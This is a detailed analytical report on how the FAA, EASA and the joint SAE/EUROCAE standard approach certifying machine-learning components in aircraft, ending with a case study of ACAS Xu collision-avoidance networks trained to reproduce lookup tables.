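The FAA began working on learned components a few years after EASA and has published much less about them. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the agency's head of aviation safety signed in July 2024, is a 31-page plan containing principles, research topics and a schedule. It is not a means of compliance (a method the agency accepts for showing that a design meets a rule), so an applicant would still have to work out with the FAA what evidence to supply.

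In 2022, an advisory committee asked for a roadmap to reduce companies' uncertainty about using AI in aircraft. In *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Trung Pham (2024), the FAA's chief scientific and technical adviser on machine learning, records two rounds of discussion with industry and says EASA's earlier work helped inform the roadmap. The Air Current, a trade publication, judged that the FAA had long ago ceded leadership in AI to EASA, but welcomed the roadmap because it made the FAA's position clear.

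### What the existing rules ask for

The FAA's basic principle is to use existing aviation rules and methods for AI except where they prove inadequate. The rules for aircraft systems require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and does not introduce an unacceptable hazard. They don't prescribe how the designer builds the system, and rules of this kind were adequate when software was first used in aircraft. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for learned components too, but it considers the supporting guidance on developing software and complex electronic hardware inadequate.

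Under the rules, the applicant states the intended function. This could be "locate the runway in the camera image" or "recommend a cruising altitude", but an inspector could not tell from either one which outputs would be wrong. For conventional software, the chain of requirements supplies that detail, but it is part of the guidance that the FAA finds inadequate.

The FAA wants developers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, never as a human, and it rules out calling a system a copilot. When automation takes over a pilot's task, the designer becomes responsible for making sure it is done safely and must specify which duties stay with people and which requirements the equipment has to meet. Unlike a pilot working from a loose instruction, a component can't be held responsible for the result, so the designer has to decide in advance what the instruction covers.

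Pham (2025) divides the responsibility further in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*. Developers of the training software are responsible for learning assurance, developers of the model for its behavior, implementers for the software on the aircraft, and the applicant for the safety of the whole aircraft. EASA uses "learning assurance" much more broadly, to include work on the data and the requirements. Under Pham's division, the model's developers would presumably be responsible for checking that the examples match what the stakeholders want.

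The FAA separates "learned AI", which is fixed before use, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service. The designer of a learned component can consider the range of conditions it will meet over its life and complete its safety assurance before use. Each retrained version needs its own assurance. Nobody could approve every version of a learning system in advance, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA leaves how to do this to research.

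The FAA also recommends that companies begin with uses where mistakes do little harm. Society accepts more risk from experimental flights and small drones than from scheduled passenger service, and the FAA suggests that DAL D may be enough even for a system that could make a small drone lose control. It hopes that experience with these uses will inform methods for more critical uses, which it thought might be ready in three to five years. Flying a small fleet can soon show whether a function meets a limit of one failure per 1,000 flight hours, but no trial program could show that a function fails less than once in a billion hours.

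### The broken links

EASA's example of the runway detector makes the roadmap's central reasoning easier to follow:

1. Engineers derive requirements from the top down. The aircraft needs to guide the pilot to the runway, so the system must display the deviation from the correct path, so the detector must find the runway's four corners in an image.
2. For conventional software, they would then write low-level requirements. They would justify these by explaining how each one follows from the level above and by showing that together they cover it.
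3. For the detector, low-level requirements would have to describe how to get from pixels to corners, which nobody knows how to do.
4. The FAA concludes that "those links are broken". The designer cannot derive requirements that directly describe the learned algorithm, and cannot validate them by showing that they cover the level above.
5. Something still has to fill the bottom of the chain. In the FAA's words, "the lower-level requirements are the learned AI implementation", which may be a network with thousands of parameters.

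If the parameters are the requirements, engineers can still trace the installed software to them and show that it performs the same arithmetic. But the FAA acknowledges that the trace goes no further than the parameters. The software would pass this check even if the network found highways instead of runways.

The Overarching Properties are also hard to apply if an applicant treats the network's parameters as the defined intended behavior. The implementation then matches that definition almost automatically, so Correctness is easy to show. The definition already includes everything in the network, which leaves nothing to examine for Innocuity. The argument therefore depends on Intent, and the applicant would have to show that thousands of numbers are correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want. A workable argument needs to define the intended behavior with something else,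 such as the component's requirements, a reference model or the data. The FAA did not choose among these in the roadmap.

In a failure modes and effects analysis, safety analysts list the ways each part could fail and work out the consequences. The FAA warns that analysts may be unable to identify a network's anomalous behavior, which would leave the list incomplete. It suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by more tests on the system and the aircraft.

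### A function and its implementation

The FAA proposed using the Overarching Properties as a framework for arguments about a learned component. It offered them as a promising alternative where the usual methods don't fit, and was still studying the approach with NASA and industry.

The roadmap also treats developing a model and implementing it in software as separate engineering problems. It describes a trained model as "just a mathematical function" and the work of putting that function into software as "entirely traditional". Engineers can check the implementation by comparing the software's outputs with the trained model's, as in EASA's process.

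The other part is to show that the trained model, $f_\theta$, is the right function. Let $f^*$ be the function that gives the answer the stakeholders want for every input. If $f^*$ is a known equation that takes too long to solve in flight, engineers can solve it on the ground and compare its answers with the model's at any input they choose. When the input is a camera image, nobody has a formula for $f^*$, so engineers have only its values at the labeled examples, $f^*(x_i) = y_i$, and only if the labels are right.

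The FAA planned to study three kinds of application: networks that replace difficult equations, networks that recognize features in an image, and networks that perceive the aircraft's surroundings. Only the first kind has an $f^*$ already defined by the equations. The FAA did not rank the three by how well a designer can record the intended behavior.

The FAA proposed that industry write a standard for black-box validation of some learned components. Engineers would judge a component by its outputs for given inputs, without examining its parameters. This avoids the broken links, since a tester without low-level requirements can still see that the component has put a runway corner in the wrong place. But the tester has to know which inputs the component will receive and which outputs are acceptable, so black-box validation still depends on a record of intended behavior.

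Until there are agreed methods, each project settles these matters in an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and an applicant work through a certification question that existing guidance does not answer. The agency planned to build general policy from this experience. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a September 2025 comparison by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, calls this approach "applications-first" and EASA's "standards-first". The FAA's approach tests the criteria on real products early, but an applicant cannot know at the outset what record of intent the agency will accept.

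### Why the FAA worries most about Innocuity

The FAA calls Innocuity the largest challenge for AI. It refers readers to an earlier passage for the explanation, but that passage does little more than name the three properties. The FAA's proposed research suggests that the reason is the "aberrant or unexpected behavior" of learned systems, which the agency wants surveyed so that designers can allow for it.

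An engineer who reuses a conventional controller from an older aircraft can find a leftover routine and disable it. A network has no separate routine to disable, because the same parameters produce both the wanted and the unwanted outputs. Engineers have to search for harmful behavior by trying inputs, without a complete list of them.

It is less clear that Innocuity is a bigger problem than Intent. Suppose a detector trained on dry runways misplaces the corners of a wet runway. If the written conditions include wet runways, the detector fails Correctness. If they leave out wet runways although pilots need to land on them, the record is incomplete and fails Intent. The error is purely an Innocuity problem only if the stakeholders don't need the detector on wet runways. An engineer therefore cannot classify much apparently aberrant behavior until someone has established the conditions of use.

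The FAA's research list also includes this problem. The agency asks whether a designer can "adequately describe the environment in which the system will operate" and define adequate performance requirements and constraints. These questions are about Intent, though the agency lists them under testing methods.

### Data and operating conditions

EASA has applicants list the parameters of the ODD, trace them to the conditions of use, and write requirements for the data. The roadmap has no equivalent objectives. The FAA tells designers to consider the range of operating conditions but doesn't ask for a list of parameters or ranges, and it sets no criteria for the data's completeness, representativeness or labels. The roadmap notes that people often cannot understand a training set's properties by inspecting it.

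The roadmap's only example of a flaw in training data is a monitor of pilots' health that works better for some ethnic groups than for others. The designer would have to show that the monitor works for the entire community of pilots. In an interview with Adams in *I'm Here to Learn*, Pham describes a different standard for a network that recognizes airports. The FAA would ask whether the network meets a minimum level of performance, but Pham was unsure whether the agency could also require it to recognize Houston's two main airports equally well.

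A minimum is usable as a requirement only once someone specifies which inputs it applies to. If a network recognizes one airport 99% of the time and another 81%, and flights divide equally between them, its average is 90%. It would meet a 90% minimum overall but not at each airport. Test data can reveal the difference between the airports, but the designer has to decide which minimum the stakeholders want.

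The FAA has since added detail at meetings with industry. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of a trained model and to show that the installed system meets them:

- Precision: how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data.
- Behavior: the model's output, which counts as intended for inputs inside the ODD and unintended for inputs outside it.
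- Expected error: a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- Level of confidence: a statistical assessment of how good the output is.
- Sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes.
- Data completeness: coverage of all valid input values by the data, "to define the intended behavior".

The last item treats the data as part of the definition of intended behavior, which the FAA had not done in the roadmap. Precision largely does so too, because the expected output comes from the data. None of the six items addresses whether the expected outputs are the ones the stakeholders want. EASA at least requires rules for annotation and a review of the labels against those rules.

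The definition of behavior also counts some wrong answers as intended behavior, such as when a detector marks a highway as a runway on a clear day inside the ODD. The precision and error measures would expose the mistake only if the test data included such a scene, correctly labeled. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize what the FAA presented at meetings, so a formal document might define the term more carefully.

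They also report that the FAA objects to the draft joint industry standard's emphasis on development processes and would rather evaluate the finished model. EASA asks for both kinds of evidence in its concept paper. But if an applicant cannot show that the test data represent real operations, tests of the finished model have the same weakness. Pham told Adams that the data must be complete but that "nobody knows how to assure that completeness requirement". The MLEAP researchers had reached a similar position a few months earlier, after testing the available methods.

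### The first approved issue paper

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, took the first learned component through the issue paper process. The component, a function called Recommended Cruise Level, suggests the best altitude to the pilot. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, a compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. The function is at DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

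Collins began with a white paper that described the network, its ODD, the source of the training data, the training process, and test results against the requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance, and the approved issue paper records that agreement. Kyle Ford of Collins told a 2025 conference panel that the work with the agency took over a year and was meant to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

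The case shows that the existing process can accommodate a learned component, but it is an easy test of Intent. A conventional algorithm for the function already existed, so engineers could calculate the right answer for inputs they chose. They have no such reference for a camera-based function. On the same panel, Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which uses machine learning for obstacle detection, said developers must prove that their training data fully represent the weather, lighting and geometry of real operations. Durand called this hard but manageable with rigor and documentation.

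### What became of the milestones

The FAA set dates for several documents that would have given applicants more information. As of December 2026, most do not appear to have been published.

| Planned item | Purpose | Date in the roadmap | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Tell applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss it early | Draft in late 2024 | No sign of publication |
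| Policy memo | List considerations for the FAA and an applicant to discuss | Draft in late 2024 | No sign of publication |
| Certification position papers | Set out stable policy for particular uses | Early 2026 | No sign of publication |
| Advisory circulars | Turn stable policy into general guidance | None given | No sign of publication |
| Issue papers | Gain experience from individual projects | Ongoing | At least one approved, for Collins |
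| Technical exchange meetings | Share methods with industry | Ongoing | Held in August 2025 |

The evidence that the documents are missing is indirect. FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on September 28, 2026, though an earlier draft could have been posted and removed. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing almost a year after the two policy drafts were due, mention neither and describe the FAA's approach in terms of the roadmap and issue papers. The FAA may have circulated drafts privately. In August 2024, Pham also promised a technical concept paper "in the near future" on machine learning and existing software standards, according to RTCA's *Webinar Taps FAA Chief Scientist for Perspective on Assuring Safety of AI/ML* (2024). Bezzecchi and colleagues do not cite one.

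The meetings continued, and *AI Verification Tools* (Agogino, 2025) summarized NASA research for the August 2025 session. At that session, officials previewed a separate framework for approving highly automated aircraft of all types (Head, 2025). In August 2026, the FAA's parent department issued the *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), but it covers the use of AI by the department's own staff.

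The delay leaves applicants dependent on issue papers. A bill before both houses of Congress in August 2026 would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process, according to Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*. The bill concerns new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis.

### FAA-funded findings in 2026

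Two FAA-funded reports on assurance appeared in the summer of 2026. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, by Paul, Prince and colleagues, applies the Overarching Properties to a highly critical use. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* assesses methods for verifying and validating learned components more broadly. It concludes that certification processes and safety assurance methods need significant advances before such components can safely do critical work. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, better ways to manage uncertainty in models, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI.

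The researchers did this work between September 2021 and September 2024, so their findings describe the field at about the time of the roadmap. The findings support the roadmap's assessment that current methods fall short, but they cannot show whether the FAA's project-by-project approach has since reduced that shortfall.

The report also examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a component's outputs in flight and switches to a backup if they go outside set limits. The FAA had raised several doubts about this in the roadmap, including how the designer knows that the monitor is right, and why the backup isn't used all the time if it can guarantee safe performance. One answer is that the backup may be safe but less capable, as when a pilot lands without the system's guidance.

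A monitor also lets engineers write down part of the intended behavior. They can require that a recommended altitude never exceed the aircraft's ceiling, even if they cannot write a rule for the best altitude. But a monitor with only that limit would accept any altitude below the ceiling, including a poor one.

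## EASA's 2025 rule proposal and the joint industry standard

EASA's concept papers are not binding, and the FAA decides what evidence it requires project by project. Two newer texts could give applicants more certainty about what is required. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, are drafting a joint standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Neither appears to have been final by early December 2026.

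### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

Chapter III, Section 2 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements do not apply directly to aircraft manufacturers, because aviation has its own body of EU law. Article 108 of the Act adds a paragraph to Regulation 2018/1139, the basic law on civil aviation, under which the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission adopts certain detailed aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components.

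This phrase lets the Commission adapt the requirements, so a manufacturer has more reason to study EASA's wording than the Act's. But the Act's idea of an intended purpose carries over. It means the use the provider intends for a system, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's documents. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for that purpose.

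An assessor applying Article 10 therefore compares the data with the provider's own statement. If the maker of a runway detector states that it is for dry runways, a data set with no wet runways could count as complete, even if pilots need the detector in the rain. In the terms of the Overarching Properties, the assessor has checked the data against the defined intended behavior but has not checked the defined intended behavior against the desired behavior. That second check has to come from aviation law, through the safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

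The EU amended the Act and the aviation law together in July 2026. For machinery, the Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into machinery law, through acts that should apply by August 2, 2028. The aviation change is only a technical correction to the existing route, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the amendment. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), says the change is meant to ensure that the high-risk requirements are applied consistently in civil aviation.

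### What EASA proposed

EASA divided its rulemaking into four subtasks in the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*:

1. A regulatory framework for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act.
2. Generic means of compliance and guidance to go with that framework.
3. Changes to the rules for the parts of aviation that Article 108 covers.
4. Changes to the rules for other parts of aviation, such as aerodromes.

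The work builds on Issue 02 of the concept paper. EASA lists 17 laws to amend, on subjects from aircraft design to the licensing of air traffic controllers.

NPA 2025-07 covers the generic part. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The specifications deal with AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*. They apply to systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) or work cooperatively with them (Level 2).

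A second proposal is supposed to connect these specifications to the regulations for each part of aviation. Until then, few of the rules that govern an aircraft project refer to them. EASA handles early applications through certification review items and special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by this route before the end of 2025.

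EASA outlined the proposal's main provisions in statements for Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press. Organizations would have to define each AI system's operational domain and ensure that its training, validation and test data accurately represent the conditions in which the system will operate. They would also have to keep the data traceable, keep the data sets independent, control data quality, and label the data where necessary.

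Read literally, EASA's summary would discourage developers from adding extra training examples of rare cases. A workable rule needs to allow such examples, for instance by setting the balance between rare and common cases in advance in the operational design domain (ODD), as MLEAP proposes.

On intended function and requirements, EASA gave more detail in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. There EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. The work includes defining requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, and a clear link to the safety assessment. EASA suggests that authorities ask an applicant:

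- what high-level task the system supports
- which decisions or actions it may influence
- where its operational domain ends
- what nobody should use it for
- whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions

Examples alone do not answer the fourth question. Ten thousand labeled pictures of runways show what the detector is for, but they do not rule out using it to find a clear stretch of road in an emergency, so someone has to write that limit down.

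In the same paper, EASA concedes that the behavior of a system that learns from data may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". It adds that nobody can separate a model's behavior from the data and learning process behind it. The FAA had described much the same problem when it wrote of broken links. EASA responds by keeping the written requirements and adding controls on the data, so the applicant has to defend both the requirements and the data as a record of what the component should do.

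The proposal also covers operation after approval. Organizations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service, and keep records that support investigations. This matters for capturing intended behavior because an aircraft in service can meet conditions that nobody listed, as the British Airways 747 did at Johannesburg. Engineers could use monitoring to identify such a condition as a missing requirement, if the indicators are sensitive to it.

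### What carried over from the concept paper

EASA's descriptions of the proposal follow the concept paper closely on assurance. Most of the visible changes are in the scope and the ethics objectives.

| Subject | Concept paper, Issue 02 | 2025 proposal, as EASA describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Define the ODD and trace it to the conditions of use | Kept: define an operational domain for each system |
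| Data | Written requirements, separate data sets, checked labels | Kept, with continuing verification |
| Criticality | No supervised learning at DAL A or B for now | Kept in principle: an initial limit on criticality |
| Learning in service | Excluded | Kept: training happens offline, and updates go through controlled changes |
| Scope | Guidance for machine learning | Broadened to a general framework for all aviation sectors |
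| Ethics | Eight separate objectives | Rearranged, with parts moved to other subjects |

The regulatory affairs team at CAE, a flight training company, calls the new requirements technology-independent, though it says the proposal also explains supervised and unsupervised learning and what assurance each needs. General wording will remain applicable longer than wording about neural networks, but it leaves an applicant with a camera-based detector to find out from the supporting guidance what a complete description of the detector would contain.

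*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from November 2025 by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, describes the plan for ethics. The plan keeps the objective on environmental impact unchanged, moves overreliance to human factors, and moves users' interaction with AI to explainability. The slides relate the objectives to articles of the AI Act, including the duty to examine data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety. That duty also bears on the component's function. If a speech recognizer misunderstands pilots with one accent more often than others, the developer has an ethical problem and probably an incomplete set of performance requirements.

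### Reactions and the second proposal

The consultation closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments in September. The clearest public reactions to the provisions on behavior and data therefore come from organizations' statements to the press.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. Applied strictly, the requirement that people understand a system's processing would exclude most of the neural networks that EASA is trying to allow, since engineers can record a network's inputs and outputs but cannot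 read its parameters as rules. EASA relies instead on explanations suited to the user and evidence about data and performance. Whether this is enough depends largely on how well the data can replace readable rules.

The ECA also warned that a system at the edge of its ODD may stop producing answers, or produce a made-up one without alerting the user. EASA says the proposal addresses behavior on data outside the intended domain. Developers therefore need to specify both the correct answers to familiar inputs and a response to unfamiliar ones, such as a warning and a blank display.

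The pilots' third concern is ownership. The ECA wants developers to use data from pilots' work only with the pilots' specific collective consent, and only for the system that the authorities originally certified. This restriction could make representative data sets harder to build, because recordings of real operations are the most direct evidence of what happens in them. A developer who collected data for one product would need new consent to use it to fill gaps in the data for another.

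EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026, but there is no sign that it had done so by early December. At the end of May, the newest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* concerned aerodromes, and in September Ryan still described the second AI proposal as a future step.

EASA's guidance has moved faster than its rulemaking. In June 2026, the agency released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), with comments due by August 12. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit facts and rules) and Level 3 systems, where the human user may be remote or absent. Applicants with such systems could soon have guidance to consult, but the first rule proposal would not cover those systems.

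### The joint industry standard

SAE's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 have worked together since 2019. They first published a taxonomy of AI terms and a statement of concerns about existing standards. Their main task is to write ED-324/ARP6983, a standard meant to do for learned components what DO-178C does for software.

The committee described its seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers supervised learning in components that stay fixed in service, on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic systems. For aircraft, it applies only up to DAL C. The applicant still performs the ordinary hazard assessment and cannot use the standard if that assessment calls for DAL A or B. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors.

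The standard shares EASA's concept of the constituent, which engineers treat as a single unit for assurance. A constituent can contain several hardware and software items or be part of one item. In a runway detector, for instance, one processor might crop the image while another runs the network, and the constituent would include both.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a W-shaped process similar to EASA's. In validation, developers establish that the constituent's requirements and architecture are correct, complete and suitable for their intended purpose. In verification, they establish that the data sets, the descriptions of data processing and the trained model each meet their own requirements.

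Requirements apply to the system, the constituent and the model, and data requirements accompany those for the model. This structure restores some of the traceability lost in training. A requirement on the model, such as a maximum error in pixels, can be traced to a requirement on the constituent and from there to the guidance the pilot needs. However, the trace ends at the model's measured performance and does not explain how the parameters produce it.

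Validation checks whether the requirements are complete, so it should catch an ODD that omits wet runways. A data set without wet runways can still pass verification if the data requirements omit them, because verification checks the data against those requirements. Reviewers therefore have to validate the data requirements against the ODD, and the ODD against the needs of the aircraft, before anyone can rely on a check of the images.

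Ordinary software standards do not handle one problem with installing a trained model. Engineers cannot confirm that the installed model matches the trained one by testing each item alone, because the result may depend on several items working together. For example, if the processor that crops the image rounds its coordinates differently from the training software, the corners could be wrong even though each item meets its own specification. Bezzecchi and colleagues place this check at the level of the integrated system or software.

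In its slides, the committee equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. An applicant can measure this, but someone still has to decide which conditions each threshold applies to, as with the FAA's minimum for recognizing airports.

The standard's publication has slipped. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, after which the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of December 31. Separate reports with supporting information and use cases are due at the end of June 2027, so early applicants may have the standard six months before the use cases.

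### What the regulators want from it

Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have recognized the joint industry standard. They recognized DO-178C through an FAA advisory circular and a matching EASA document, each accepting it as a means of compliance, so a manufacturer could prepare one body of evidence for both authorities. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for companies that would benefit, want the agencies to be ready to recognize the joint standard in the same way.

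Under EASA's conditions, the standard must continue to serve both aircraft and air traffic systems, cover the whole path from the model to the constituent, and reflect a wide range of industry practice drawn from multiple use cases. The late date of the use-case report could make the last condition harder to judge. EASA was also worried that the standard would not be ready in time to support its rules, and it published its first proposal without the standard.

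The FAA's objection to the draft's emphasis on process is more basic. Evidence about the process and evidence about the finished model can reveal different faults. Records of how annotators labeled the images can reveal a wrong instruction applied to every image, which a test using the same labels would miss, while testing the finished detector can reveal faults that a well-documented process failed to prevent. An applicant who wants approval from both EASA and the FAA will probably need both kinds of evidence.

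The agencies agree on much else. Both accept that existing development standards are insufficient for learned components, want training to finish before use, and are starting with less critical functions. Neither agency lowers the level of rigor for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system. EASA rules this out, and the FAA gave no such reduction to the network in Collins Aerospace's cruise altitude function.

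If the two agencies do not both recognize the standard, they have other ways to reduce duplication. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest running joint pilot projects and using the existing US–EU safety agreement, under which each authority can accept the other's findings. They also want the agencies to publish more detailed issue papers and certification review items for common uses. These would be particularly helpful for describing a component's intended behavior, since a second applicant could see what description an authority had accepted from the first.

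### Showing that the record is complete

The texts differ most clearly in how an applicant would show that nothing is missing from the recorded behavior. Let $P$ be the conditions in which the aircraft relies on the component, $D$ the conditions in its ODD, and $S$ its labeled examples. If engineers divide $D$ into cells $D_1, \dots, D_K$ and want at least $m$ examples in each, a complete record has to satisfy at least these conditions:

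$$P \subseteq D, \qquad |S \cap D_j| \ge m \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad y_i = f^*(x_i) \ \text{ for every example}$$

The operational design domain (ODD) must include every relevant condition, the examples must cover the ODD, and each label must be the answer the stakeholders want.

| Text | The ODD covers the need | The examples cover the ODD | The labels are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposal | A defined operational domain, with validation evidence | Evidence that the data represent operating conditions | Quality controls on labeling |
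| Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | Validation that the constituent's requirements are complete | Verification of data sets against their requirements | The same verification, if the requirements address labels |
| The FAA's expectations, as told to industry | No separate item | Data covering all valid input values | No separate item: precision takes the expected output from the data |

The middle condition is the only one of the three that a developer can check by counting, and researchers have concentrated on it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) interprets EASA's concept paper as requiring evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps, and treats the number of dimensions as a significant engineering hurdle. Even a full grid would provide no evidence about a parameter that nobody listed. For example, if the ODD omits standing water,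 a developer could fill every cell without including any images of a wet runway.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues more broadly that neither ED-324 nor NPA 2025-07 has a structural criterion for completeness, meaning a test that someone could apply to the governing document itself. It attributes the problem partly to neural networks giving different outputs for the same input. This is mistaken for the components these texts cover, because a network with frozen parameters normally gives the same output each time. The paper's criticism of the completeness criteria doesn't depend on that point.

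A structural criterion would help in a limited way. For example, the standard could require every ODD parameter to have a range, a source, and a stated response to inputs outside that range. A simple program could then find blank entries but not the missing row for standing water, so expert review would remain the main evidence that the ODD covers the need.

Conventional software also depends on expert review, but engineers can also expose missing requirements by measuring code coverage, which reveals little about a neural network. The in-service monitoring in EASA's proposal could partly take the place of code coverage, but it would detect a missing condition only after an aircraft had met it. That is easier to accept for a DAL D advisory function than for one whose failure could cause a crash.

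## A collision avoidance network trained to copy a table

ACAS Xu, the drone collision avoidance system that the MLEAP project used as a test case, has tables that specify what advice to give in about 450 million situations. Researchers trained neural networks to reproduce these tables in far less memory. Engineers can therefore compare each network with a separate, detailed record of its intended behavior, which camera-based systems lack, but they still have to decide whether the tables are right.

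### How the tables are computed

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, the planned successor to TCAS II, which warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft as a last resort. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that TCAS II often gives unnecessary alerts. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives instructions to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu adds instructions to turn. The International Federation of Airworthiness says that ACAS Xa has been in service for years and that pilots follow its instructions over the controller's when the two conflict.

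The designers of ACAS X don't write its advice by hand. As Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, explain, they treat an encounter as a Markov decision process. This is a model in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities and has a cost. A computer then finds the cheapest action in every situation:

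$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total cost of giving advice $a$ in situation $s$, and $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost. The encounter model supplies $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that situation $s'$ comes next. The computer works backward from the end of an encounter, where the aircraft have either come too close or not. In flight, the system gives the advice with the lowest $Q$.

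The costs determine when the system issues an alert. Suppose a near-collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 100. If flying straight on has a 2% risk of near-collision, its expected cost is 200. If turning left cuts the risk to 0.5%, its expected cost is 50 plus 100 for the alert, or 150, so the system advises the turn. If the designers raise the cost of an alert to 200, the expected cost of turning rises to 250 and the system doesn't alert.

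The real tables contain choices of this kind. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021) reports that costs can jump from 0 to 15,000 when the intruder is within 5,000 feet, and that in places returning to "clear of conflict" costs an extra 4,000 if the system is already advising a turn.

Seven quantities describe a situation in the horizontal part of ACAS Xu: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The advice is one of five options: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. There is one table for each previous advice. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the number of values for each of the other six quantities,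 from which the size of a table follows:

$$10 \times 41 \times 39 \times 39 \times 12 \times 12 = 89{,}799{,}840 \text{ situations}$$

Each table takes up 944 MB, so the five need about 4.7 GB. A current flight management computer may have only 512 MB of memory, according to Christensen and colleagues.

Researchers at Stanford therefore proposed replacing the tables with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has 300 units and takes up about 53 KB, so all 45 take up about 2.4 MB. Machine learning is used here only to save memory, since a conventional solution already exists. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) suggests that engineers may be able to show that such simple systems have no unintended functionality.

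### What the tables do to the three properties

If the tables are the defined intended behavior, Correctness means agreeing with them. Let $G$ be the set of situations in the tables. The networks are correct on $G$ if

$$\text{network}(s) = \text{table}(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in G$$

Christensen and colleagues make this the main functional requirement for their collision avoidance networks. It is stricter than an accuracy target because a single wrong answer violates it, and easier to check because a computer can try every situation in $G$.

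The usual separation of training and test data serves no purpose here, because the network is trained on every entry in the table. Damour and colleagues encourage overfitting, which engineers normally try to prevent, because they want the network to copy the table as closely as possible.

Innocuity covers less here than usual, mainly the network's behavior on inputs between or beyond the tables' entries. The tables prescribe advice for every situation in $G$, so bad advice there is either a copying error or a fault in the tables.

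Because the network is trained to copy the tables, the stakeholders have to judge whether the tables capture the intended behavior. This depends on whether the encounter model reflects how aircraft really fly, and whether the costs strike the balance they want between collisions and needless alerts. Pagetti (2023), in slides on the system, gives its intended function as "the intruder should not enter in the ownship envelope". Nobody can check 450 million entries against that sentence by reading them, so reviewers have to examine the encounter model and the costs, and run simulations. Standards bodies published a standard for ACAS Xu in 2020, so experts have already reviewed the design, which gives an applicant some help.

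The tables don't record all of the original system's behavior. Real encounters fall between the listed situations, and researchers disagree about how the system handles them. Christensen and colleagues write that it interpolates between the costs of neighboring entries, while Boniol and colleagues say it uses the nearest entry. The two rules can give different advice near a boundary between "weak left" and "weak right", so a complete record must include the rule along with the tables.

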